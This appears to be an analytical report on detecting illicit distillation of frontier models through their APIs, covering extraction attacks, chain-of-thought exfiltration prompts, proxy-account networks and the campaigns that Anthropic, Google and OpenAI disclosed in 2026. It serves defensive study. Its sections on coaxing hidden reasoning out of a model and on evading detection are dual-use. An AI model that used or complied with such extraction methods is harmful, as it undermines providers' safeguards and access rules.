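# Can a frontier AI model detect illicit distillation in real time?

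## What distillation is and when it counts as illicit

Distillation is a way of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. American companies and government agencies say that rivals, most of them Chinese, have also been covertly distilling American models at scale since 2024, using the same kind of paid access that any customer can buy. A provider, the company that serves the teacher model, would like to detect this as it happens. The teacher is one candidate for detecting it, because a model capable enough to be worth copying might also be capable enough to notice the copying.

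### Teacher and student

Suppose a company has a large model that recognises objects in photographs and wants a small one for phones. It could train the small model on labelled photographs, each with one right answer. Or it could run the photographs through the large model and train the small one on the probabilities the large model gives to each possible answer, including the wrong ones. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named this second method distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and explained why the probabilities of wrong answers are useful. For a picture of a BMW, the large model might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. These probabilities show the small model how the large one generalises, which the label "BMW" alone does not.

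A confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one answer, so the rest barely affects training. The remedy is a setting called temperature. The model computes a score $z_i$ (a logit) for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and raising it flattens the distribution. If a teacher's logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0, the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005% at $T=1$, and about 70%, 21% and 9% at $T=5$. The order is the same, but the two smaller probabilities are now large enough for the student to learn from.

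The student computes its own probabilities at the same high temperature, and training minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

$$L = \lambda\, T^2\, H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\lambda)\, H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big)$$

Here $p$ stands for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's, $y$ for the correct label, and the superscript for the temperature. $H(a,b) = -\sum_i a_i \log b_i$ is the cross-entropy, which grows as the student's probabilities move away from the target. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients of the first term, which shrink as $1/T^2$. Hinton and colleagues got their best results when they gave the correct labels much less weight than the teacher's probabilities.

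On a standard test of handwritten digits, their small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after distillation, compared with 67 for the teacher. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they adjusted a single number, its learned bias against answering "3".

A customer who rents a chatbot cannot do this. An API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model, returns text and keeps back the full table of probabilities behind each word. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, makes the point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*: the technical form of distillation is impossible through an API, and what now goes by the name is better described as synthetic data. The student's developer collects the teacher's answers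 and trains the student to predict them. For a request $x$ and a response made of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This is the second term of the 2015 loss, with the teacher's text in place of the correct label. The student learns which word the teacher produced but not the probabilities it assigned to the alternatives. Each example therefore teaches less, which is probably one reason distillers want so many.

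### What makes it illicit

Illicit distillation is distillation from a provider's model that breaks the provider's terms or access rules. It is a form of model extraction, a class of attacks that reconstruct a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. Published definitions tend to be narrower, and they disagree. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reserves the term for covert, industrial-scale campaigns to replicate a model's capabilities without authorisation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, uses the term "adversarial" and requires both unauthorised access and a foreign adversary who benefits.

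Whether distillation counts as illicit depends on the definition, as the case of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, a lawyer for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked Musk in court whether xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology, and he answered, "Partly." Providers' terms generally forbid using their APIs to build competing models, so this may well have been a breach. But it cannot be adversarial distillation as the think tank defines it, because xAI is American.

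Authorised distillation is easier to define, at least in typical cases. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, counts distillation within one company as authorised, along with distillation from open models whose licence permits it. OpenAI also sells business customers tools for distilling its models. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, is a less clear case. CNAS lists it among the legitimate examples, but Lambert, who worked on Olmo, writes in Interconnects that the Olmo models draw on both open and closed teachers. He mentions them while arguing that distilling closed models has always been a grey area.

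Distillation is different from stealing a model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Whoever steals the weights has the model itself. A distiller never touches them, so a provider's defences against intruders and disloyal staff do not stop distillation. The legal commentator Bahrad Sokhansanj stresses that the model remains a black box to the distiller (Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). The distiller gets mostly text that any paying customer could have obtained.

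That last fact also makes illicit distillation hard to tell from ordinary heavy use. A company that uses a model to grade thousands of essays, or to write worked solutions for a mathematics tutor, sends requests much like a distiller's. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every extraction method in its brief also has benign uses.

So the definition depends on who is asking, under which terms, and what somebody later does with the output. The same request and response, word for word, can be legitimate in one case and illicit in another. Later use is the hardest of these conditions for a detector to assess. Many people in China reach American models through resellers, some of which sell their customers' logs to model makers for distillation (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). Anthropic reports that some Chinese developers also passed their own users' requests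 to Claude without telling the users, and kept the answers for training. The person who typed such a request may have wanted only help with some code, and somebody else decided, possibly weeks later, to use the exchange as training data.

### The dispute over legitimacy and importance

Providers object first to the loss of safeguards. Models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the protections that stop the teacher from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic later reported from its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either. The student that recognised 3s without having seen any makes this more plausible, although that student had the teacher's full probabilities, which an API student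 doesn't get.

The national-security case builds on this. CNAS argues that distillation lets Chinese developers make up for their shortage of advanced chips, since American hardware does the computing, and that China's military and security services already use models from DeepSeek, one of the accused companies. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. Anthropic also objected on commercial grounds in a letter to US lawmakers quoted by Uren, complaining that distillation turns hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment into a "massive subsidy" for competitors.

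Critics dispute what the offence is called and how serious it is, though most do not defend the fake accounts. In Interconnects, Lambert calls "distillation attacks" a horrible term because distillation is standard practice across the industry and providers have hardly ever enforced their terms of service against it. On this view, hacking, false identities and jailbreaking (tricking a model into giving up what its provider meant to hide) are wrong, but the training that follows is ordinary.

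Sokhansanj reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds. He argues that copyright does not fit because an AI system cannot be an author. Patents do not fit either, and trade secret law fits badly because anyone with an account can see ordinary outputs. Breaching terms of service is generally not enough for liability under the main US hacking statute, though using false accounts to get around a ban might be. He accepts that the trade secret argument would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, the text it writes while working through a task, but wrote in July 2026 that no evidence showed this. Anthropic has since reported that labs recovered hidden reasoning traces. If that is right, his exception applies to at least some campaigns.

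Providers also face a charge of hypocrisy, because their frontier models learned from other people's writing. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a suit by authors over pirated books. The charge affects how much sympathy the providers deserve, but not whether anyone broke their access rules.

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* covered the accusations of February 2026, and Alibaba did not immediately respond in June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Moonshot employees responded in July, after the release of its model Kimi K3. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled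 copy and credited original architecture (李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*), which leaves open whether distilled data was used in training. Another employee, Randy Xian, answered the claim that K3 had copied Anthropic's Fable 5 by joking that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days between the two releases, as Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. The short gap doesn't rule out distillation, because a developer can add distilled data late in training. Fable may also have been available for longer than 15 days, since Uren describes Anthropic as restoring access to it at the start of that period, which implies that it had been available earlier.

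The Chinese government has replied more fully. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked evidence and that many US companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*). In September, it called distillation a neutral and common technique and called the American advisory a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

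How much distillation contributes to Chinese models is less certain than either government suggests. Lambert judged in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 reported exchanges were negligible. He estimated the traffic of Moonshot and MiniMax at 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully, but doubted that distillation was crucial, because large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, requires the student to generate its own attempts (Interconnects). In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), the researcher Beren Millidge grants that distillation helps but also thinks its effect is oversold. 李 reports that even Dean Ball of OpenAI conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance, although OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation two months later (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

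The volumes behind the February estimates are now out of date. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July 2026 alone, more than nine times the February total for three companies. But Lambert's point about reinforcement learning does not depend on volume. Measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and CNAS admits that outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS instead infers that distillation helps, because well-run firms would not go to such trouble for nothing. That inference does not show that distillation is "core". The agencies' advisory is also careless in places. It says DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025.

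### The argument to be tested

Three numbers describe how well a detector works. The true positive rate is the share of real attacks it flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate traffic it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts are distilling, and a detector flags 90 of them along with 99 of the 9,900 honest ones. Its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is only 1%, but its precision is 48% because 99 of its 189 alarms are for honest accounts.

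The case for thinking that a frontier model could detect illicit distillation in real time has five premises:

1. Distillation requests carry a recognisable sign.
2. What one request lacks, the traffic as a whole supplies.
3. The verdict can come before the copied data is useful.
4. The model being copied is fit to give the verdict.
5. The verdict can be acted on without harming honest users.

The argument still works if premise 1 is false, as long as premise 2 is true, because a pattern across many requests would be enough without a sign in each one. But premises 3, 4 and 5 must all be true.

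## How a model is copied through its public interface

A detector has to work from the requests distillers send, and these are of several different kinds. Distillers ask a model for answers, for the reasoning behind answers, and for grades on another model's work. Premise 1, that distillation requests carry a recognisable sign, may hold for some of these kinds but not others.

### From parameters to behaviour

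Early extraction attacks went after a model's parameters. Around 2016, companies were renting out simple classifiers that returned a probability with each prediction, and Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that these probabilities gave the model away. One common classifier, logistic regression, computes its probability $p$ for an input $x$ from a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$:

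$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

The customer picks $x$ and receives $p$, so each request gives one linear equation in the unknowns. A model with $d$ inputs has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ suitable requests are enough to solve for all of them. Tramèr and colleagues copied a digit-recognition model hosted by Amazon with 650 requests in 70 seconds.

This algebra does not work on a whole large language model, which has billions of parameters in many nonlinear layers, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues found in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that it works on the last layer. That layer multiplies an internal vector $h$ by a matrix $W$ to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, $z = Wh$. Each score vector has tens of thousands of entries, but if $h$ has only 2,048, all the score vectors lie in a 2,048-dimensional space. Anyone who obtains enough score vectors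 can count the dimensions and recover $W$, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues did this to two small OpenAI models for less than $20. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) that many providers have since restricted access to token probabilities because of this risk.

Even when the attack succeeds, it recovers only one layer, which is useless without the others. A rival developer also has little need for another company's parameters, because it has its own trained model and lacks only particular skills. It can acquire those skills from the text that a provider must give customers in order to sell access. So copying behaviour is now the main concern.

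### Choosing a skill, writing tasks and filtering responses

A distiller first decides what to copy. CNAS points out that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often. The Frontier Model Forum lists four common targets: mathematical or scientific reasoning, agentic coding and tool use, processing of images and other non-text material, and general reasoning. (An "agentic" model carries out a job over many steps, running programs and reading the results, instead of answering once.) The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 focused on agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, which it considers Claude's most distinctive abilities.

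For the tasks, Libon and colleagues distinguish between a data budget, the number of distinct prompts a distiller has, and a query budget, the total number of calls it can make. Good prompts are expensive to produce in bulk. An extra call costs only the price of its tokens, though it adds some risk of exceeding a usage limit or attracting attention. A distiller with 10,000 problems and money for 40,000 calls can send each problem four times and keep the best answer. If it has 100,000 problems and the same money, it has to choose which ones to send.

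A program then sends the tasks and stores the responses, and the distiller discards refusals, wrong answers and responses with garbled formatting. When answers are checkable, software can find the wrong ones cheaply by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. The filtering and training happen on the distiller's own computers, so Libon and colleagues count them as free. The provider sees the tasks and responses but not the filtering or training, so it never learns which responses the distiller kept.

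A student can also learn from the teacher indirectly. Lambert describes in Interconnects how a developer might use a commercial model to produce a first batch of data, train a small specialised model on it, and then use that small model to produce large amounts of data. He gives the example of olmOCR, a model that turns PDFs into clean text. The commercial model's provider would see only the first batch, and each additional stage makes it harder to tell how much the original teacher contributed.

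OpenAI has rewritten its usage policies to cover most of this chain. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), since 20 November 2026 the policies have forbidden anyone building a substitute for OpenAI's models from using those models or their outputs to prepare training data or tasks, grade or rank answers, or select data. The ban also covers people who do this for somebody else or who train no model themselves.

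### What the student learns from each kind of data

The simplest data set pairs each task with the teacher's answer, which the student learns to predict through supervised fine-tuning. The student learns the content, format and level of detail of good answers, and the teacher's usual choice of approach. But it sees only finished work, so on hard problems it may learn what a solution looks like without learning how to find one. These requests look like ordinary questions to the provider. The Forum describes requests aimed at image processing that ask the model to label pictures, or to draw a chart and then analyse it.

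OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) warns that reasoning traces can reveal information withheld from the final answer. A student model that trains on traces learns how to break a problem down as well as what to answer. Traces also tend to be long, with false starts and corrections, and the student learns to predict every token in them.

Providers now hide reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, or replace them with summaries, so distillers try to get the model to write out its reasoning in its visible output. In what the Forum calls chain-of-thought exfiltration, the distiller sets a scenario, specifies how the model should answer, and asks for the reasoning along with the solution to a hard scientific or visual problem. The distiller then stores the question, answer and reasoning together. In chain-of-thought critiquing, the distiller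 asks the model to improve a draft piece of reasoning, which gives clues to how the model organises its own. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used another variant, asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. This reconstruction may differ from the model's actual reasoning, but it can still serve as training data. All these requests are more conspicuous than plain questions, though a mathematics tutor might also send some of them.

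Grades work differently, because the student need not imitate any of the teacher's text. In reinforcement learning the student writes several answers to one question, something scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A common method compares each score $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score and $s$ is its standard deviation. Suppose four answers score 2, 4, 4 and 10. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 3, so the last answer gets $A = 1.67$ and the first gets $A = -1$. Training then makes the student more likely to give answers like the last and less likely to give answers like the first. A program can score arithmetic, but somebody has to judge an essay or a legal argument. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude do this by marking answers against a rubric. Reinforcement learning still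 needs the student's own attempts, as Lambert points out, but the teacher can decide which attempts count as good.

A grading request contains a question, a set of criteria and an answer that someone else wrote, and the response may be a single number. Companies that test their own chatbots send similar requests. The Forum also describes chain-of-thought autograding, in which the distiller asks the model to explain what it treats as quality, how it spots errors and how it weighs one factor against another. The response then contains both a grade and reasoning.

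In another of the Forum's methods, the distiller puts the same prompts to teacher and student and trains a third model, a discriminator, to tell their responses apart. The student then earns its reward by producing responses that the discriminator takes for the teacher's. The provider sees none of this scoring. It receives only the prompts, which may be ordinary questions. (The Forum calls this method "prompt generation for reinforcement learning", which is easy to confuse with having the teacher invent the tasks.)

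Distillers can use the teacher model to generate training tasks. Anthropic says that some want tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. Each task needs a problem and a way to check an answer, such as a known result or a set of software tests. The student model practises on these tasks and learns from its own successes and failures, so it may never train on one of the teacher's solutions. Distillers ask for new problems or variations on old ones, as a publisher or a software testing team might. A detector built to catch people harvesting answers or reasoning could easily miss these requests.

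The last kind of data is a record of the teacher working as an agent. The teacher outputs a request to open a file or run a command, the distiller's software carries it out and returns the result, and the teacher generates the next step. The student can learn from the full record which tool to use when, and how to recover from a failed command. The Forum says that distillers who collect these records want the full task-solving behaviour as well as the reasoning. The training loss is the same as for plain answers, except that developers usually compute it only on the tokens the teacher generated, because the student doesn't need to predict tool output such as compiler messages.

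Each step of a coding job normally reaches the provider as a separate request, and the traffic resembles that of a programmer using a coding assistant. One job can account for dozens of exchanges, so distillers' coding campaigns probably involve fewer distinct tasks than the reported exchange counts suggest.

### How much data is enough

The best-known low figure is 1,000 examples, reported by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues in *s1* (January 2025), which aimed to give a model strong mathematical reasoning with as few resources as possible. They gathered 59,029 questions and collected an answer and a reasoning trace for each from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, whose API returned its reasoning at the time. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that smaller models could already solve, then selected 1,000 from the rest, spreading them across 50 subject areas and favouring long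 traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters, on this set took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips.

On the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model scored 26.7% before training and 50.0% after training on the thousand selected examples. A technique that made it reason for longer raised the score to 56.7%. Training on a thousand examples picked at random gave 36.7%, and training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, only one more correct answer than training on the selected thousand.

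The student already knew a great deal of mathematics, and the 1,000 examples seem mainly to have taught it to reason at length before answering, so this result does not show that anyone can copy a frontier model with 1,000 requests. The examples were also selected from the responses to more than 59,000 requests, with much of the filtering done after collection. A provider watching that traffic would have seen nearly 60 times as many exchanges as the student trained on.

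DeepSeek used far more data in an authorised distillation of its own model. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes training six smaller open models on about 800,000 samples, using supervised fine-tuning alone. About 600,000 were reasoning samples, which DeepSeek had filtered to remove wrong answers and muddled text. The rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions. The student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the same competition, compared with 79.8% for the teacher. A student with 7 billion scored 55.5%, about level with the much larger s1 model. More data probably helped, but the two projects also used different teachers, so the amount of data does not explain the whole difference.

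Neither count takes account of how unequal the examples are. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, offer one way to measure the value of a prompt $x$ with response $y$:

$$v(x,y) = -\big\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta),\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big\rangle$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the student's loss on the skill the distiller wants, $\theta$ is the student's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the student assigns to the response. The value is positive when making that response more likely also lowers the loss. A problem the student can already solve adds little, which fits the weak result for random examples in s1.

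The amount needed also depends on what happens after distillation. DeepSeek tried large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter model and reached only 47.0% on the competition, far below its distilled student. By contrast, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost all their tests when both used the same questions. The results may differ because DeepSeek's teacher was much larger than its students, while Javaheri and colleagues mostly used a teacher with 14 billion parameters. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best in their experiments, though they had the resources to test the combination only on students of up to 3 billion parameters.

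They explain this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost always fail on one try but has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. Distillation raised pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries, for large $k$, so the student could solve more problems at least occasionally. Reinforcement learning then made those occasional successes reliable, which it cannot do for a problem the student never solves. A distiller who plans to use reinforcement learning afterward may therefore need the teacher only until the student sometimes succeeds. This is a reason to expect distillers to collect less data from the teacher, but not a basis for estimating how much less.

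No single threshold separates a harmless number of exchanges from a useful one. Lambert called DeepSeek's 150,000 reported exchanges with Claude negligible. That is less than a fifth of the data used to train DeepSeek's own distilled models, but 150 times the size of the s1 training set. Their value depends on what they contained, and if they were grading requests or carefully chosen reasoning problems, Lambert's judgment seems too hasty. A narrow skill could be copied in a few thousand exchanges, which would leave a detector much less time than the millions reported for the largest campaigns suggest.

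### Full traces and summaries

The s1 researchers could read their teacher model's full reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now generally return summaries instead. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* used an experiment to argue for this practice, which 日本時事新聞 describes in detail. The teacher was a model of the GPT-6 Astra class, working on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries that users see and the other on the exact reasoning traces, then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning. It tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components, and on SEC-bench Pro, another security benchmark.

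| Stage | Reasoning budget in the test | Benchmark | Summaries | Exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Maximum | ExploitBench | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| Before reinforcement learning | Maximum | SEC-bench Pro | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | Maximum (about 520,000 tokens) | ExploitBench | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | Maximum (about 520,000 tokens) | SEC-bench Pro | 30.6% | 38.4% |
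| After reinforcement learning | About 16,000 tokens | ExploitBench | 18.0% | 13.6% |

The student trained on exact traces won on both tests when it had a large reasoning budget, but lost on ExploitBench when the budget was small. A plausible explanation is that full traces teach a student to reason at length, so a small budget cuts it off before it finishes. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) also reports that the advantage persisted at higher budgets after reinforcement learning. OpenAI concluded that large quantities of exact traces, even from permitted work, can give a student skills beyond the original tasks, and that protecting the traces limits this transfer.

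The figures support a weaker claim. After reinforcement learning, the student trained with summaries reached 73% of the score of the student trained with traces on ExploitBench, and 80% on SEC-bench Pro, where it had started near zero. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between them from 11.8 points to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro but widened it from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench. Hiding the traces therefore made distillation less effective in this experiment, but the remaining data was still useful. OpenAI tested one starting model with one training recipe and says it will try others.

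Academic work is less encouraging for providers. Allouah and colleagues found that students gained some ability from commercial models' summaries even with simple training. Javaheri and colleagues report that, when followed by reinforcement learning, training on what current APIs return can improve a student's reasoning about as much as training on the full traces. They used small students and mathematics problems, while OpenAI used a far stronger teacher and security tasks, so both results could be right for their settings. A well-funded rival would also do much more than a light round of reinforcement learning, and the results from OpenAI's two benchmarks conflict on whether that would close the gap.

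Hiding reasoning traces also hurts honest customers. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for these tokens and need to see them to notice when an autonomous agent is going wrong, ideally before it does something destructive.

Hiding a model's reasoning traces does make some distillation easier to detect. A distiller who wants the exact reasoning can't get it with ordinary questions and has to send prompts that try to extract it, and the provider can look for these distinctive prompts. They aren't needed if the distiller settles for answers, summaries, grades or new exercises.

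## Campaigns disclosed in 2026 and how they were found

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each described distillation campaigns against their models in 2026, and their accounts give some idea of how providers find distillers. Providers have to recognize that a set of requests is an attempt to copy the model and work out who sent it. A real-time detector only has to recognize the attempt, but much of the published evidence is about who was responsible.

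### Proxy networks

Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to Anthropic, Chinese AI developers get around this by buying access from proxy networks. A proxy network is a reseller's pool of accounts that passes many customers' requests to a provider under other names.

The reseller opens accounts under false pretences, most often by abusing programmes for education, security research and start-ups. A customer's request goes to the reseller, whose software forwards it through one of these accounts and sends back the response, so the provider sees a request from an account that looks legitimate. Some of the accounts are with Anthropic and others are with cloud platforms that also sell Claude.

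One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A distiller could send 100,000 requests a day through a pool that size and average only five per account, and the same account might also carry other customers' requests. Banning accounts one at a time also achieves little. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

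American officials describe the same market. According to ASIS International, an April 2026 White House memo alleged that Chinese campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, along with jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI gives the resellers' informal name, "transfer stations". It reports that when a provider blocks one route, the distillers' software automatically switches to another. Some requests pass through aggregators, services that sell access to many companies' models and automatically hide information that would identify the user. Companies also save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

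### DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a legitimate programmer using a coding agent could reach in a few weeks. But Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came from only "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each.

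Individual requests could look harmless. Any business might write the prompt Anthropic gives as an approximate example, which tells Claude it is an expert data analyst and asks for insights based on real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. But variations on such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all focused on the same narrow skill. Anthropic considers this combination of volume, repetition and focus characteristic of distillation, and statistical detectors are meant to measure it.

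DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest of the three, at over 150,000 exchanges. Besides grades and written-out reasoning, it sought censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic thinks the purpose was to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Few American customers would need such alternatives, but a foreign company adapting a chatbot for the Chinese market might.

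The DeepSeek accounts also sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. To Anthropic, this looked like load balancing, or spreading work over several accounts to get more done, avoid interruptions and, in this case, avoid detection. Anthropic then traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek using request metadata, the information that accompanies a request apart from its text. OpenAI made a similar accusation to the House Select Committee on China, saying that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security.

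Moonshot's requests covered coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision and the development of computer-use agents. The campaign used several types of account, which made it harder to recognise as one operation. Moonshot later took a more targeted approach and tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic identified Moonshot from request metadata that matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. Anthropic does not say which details matched, but the distillers had evidently been careless. A distiller who uses aggregators to obscure metadata would be less likely to leave such identifying details.

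MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total, with over 13 million exchanges aimed at agentic coding and at using and coordinating tools. Anthropic attributed the campaign through metadata and "infrastructure indicators", then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The speed is some evidence of distillation, but honest customers also switch to new models on release day, and a reseller could cause the same shift by changing its default model.

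The MiniMax campaign is the only one of the three that Anthropic says it caught while it was still active, before MiniMax released the model it was training. The traffic presumably continued for some time after detection, since Anthropic writes that it could observe the campaign's whole life cycle, from the generation of data to the launch of the model. Anthropic may have chosen to watch, or new accounts may have replaced the ones it banned.

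Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in all three attributions. Besides metadata, it relied on correlations between IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) and, in some cases, on industry partners that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The evidence may well be strong, but Anthropic published none of it, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic also did not say when the campaigns began or ended, or when it noticed the ones by DeepSeek and Moonshot.

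The totals are also uncertain. If the accounts carried other customers' requests, the number of exchanges depends on how well Anthropic separated those requests from the distillation traffic, and it gives no estimate of its error. The traffic can't show how much of the output each company used for training, or how much it helped. Anthropic also has a stake in the findings, because it argues in the same announcement that distillation strengthens the case for restricting China's access to chips, a policy it has long supported.

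Anthropic publicly accused Alibaba in June 2026, but the 151 million exchanges it attributes to the company continued into July. If those dates are right, neither detection nor publicity stopped the requests immediately.

### What Google meant by "real time"

Google is the only one of the three providers that explicitly says it recognised a campaign in real time. It made the claim in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a report on the misuse of AI published on 12 February 2026 by Google Threat Intelligence Group, the unit that tracks hackers and other threats.

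The campaign tried to make Google's Gemini models reveal their full reasoning instead of the usual summary. One instruction in the prompts told Gemini to write its "thinking content" in the main language of the user's input. Google identified over 100,000 prompts and inferred from the wide variety of tasks they covered that somebody wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English.

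Google mentions real-time detection in only one line of a results table, where it says its systems recognised the attack and lowered its risk, "protecting internal reasoning traces". It does not say how long recognition took, how many of the 100,000 prompts had already arrived, or whether Gemini itself, a separate classifier or a human analyst recognised the attack.

The line could mean that a filter checked each response as Gemini produced it and kept the raw reasoning out. Such a filter can be very fast, and it can work even if no one has detected a campaign. The line could also mean that Google noticed the pattern across many prompts while they were still coming in. Elsewhere in the report, Google mentions "real-time proactive defenses" that can make a student model perform worse. This suggests that its systems can change responses as they go out, but Google does not say that they did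 so here.

Google seems most likely to mean that it filtered each response, because the only result it reports is that the traces stayed hidden. It does not say that it stopped the requests or withheld the answers. If Gemini kept answering, the sender could have collected up to 100,000 answers with summaries, which a student model can learn from. The high number of prompts also makes it unlikely that Google cut the sender off at the first suspicious one. The report therefore supports the claim that a provider can protect hidden reasoning as a response goes out, but does not establish that Google can recognise distillation in general before the distiller has useful data.

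Google does not say who was responsible in this case or how many accounts were involved. It blames extraction attempts in general on private companies and researchers "all over the world", and says it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks. Google's range of suspects is broader than the American government's, whose statements are about China. Google also says these attackers have legitimate API access. A detector that looks only for fake accounts and Chinese resellers would miss a distiller that signs up under its own name.

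### OpenAI's July campaign

OpenAI disclosed its case on 30 September 2026. The operators manipulated the model so that its hidden reasoning appeared in text they could read. They did not break OpenAI's encryption, get into a database or gain direct access to stored conversations.

Johnson (2026) describes the distillation campaign against OpenAI in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, an article for the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. Activity began at a low level on 1 July and grew gradually. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same extraction pattern. By 28 July the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI said it had "fully disrupted" the operation.

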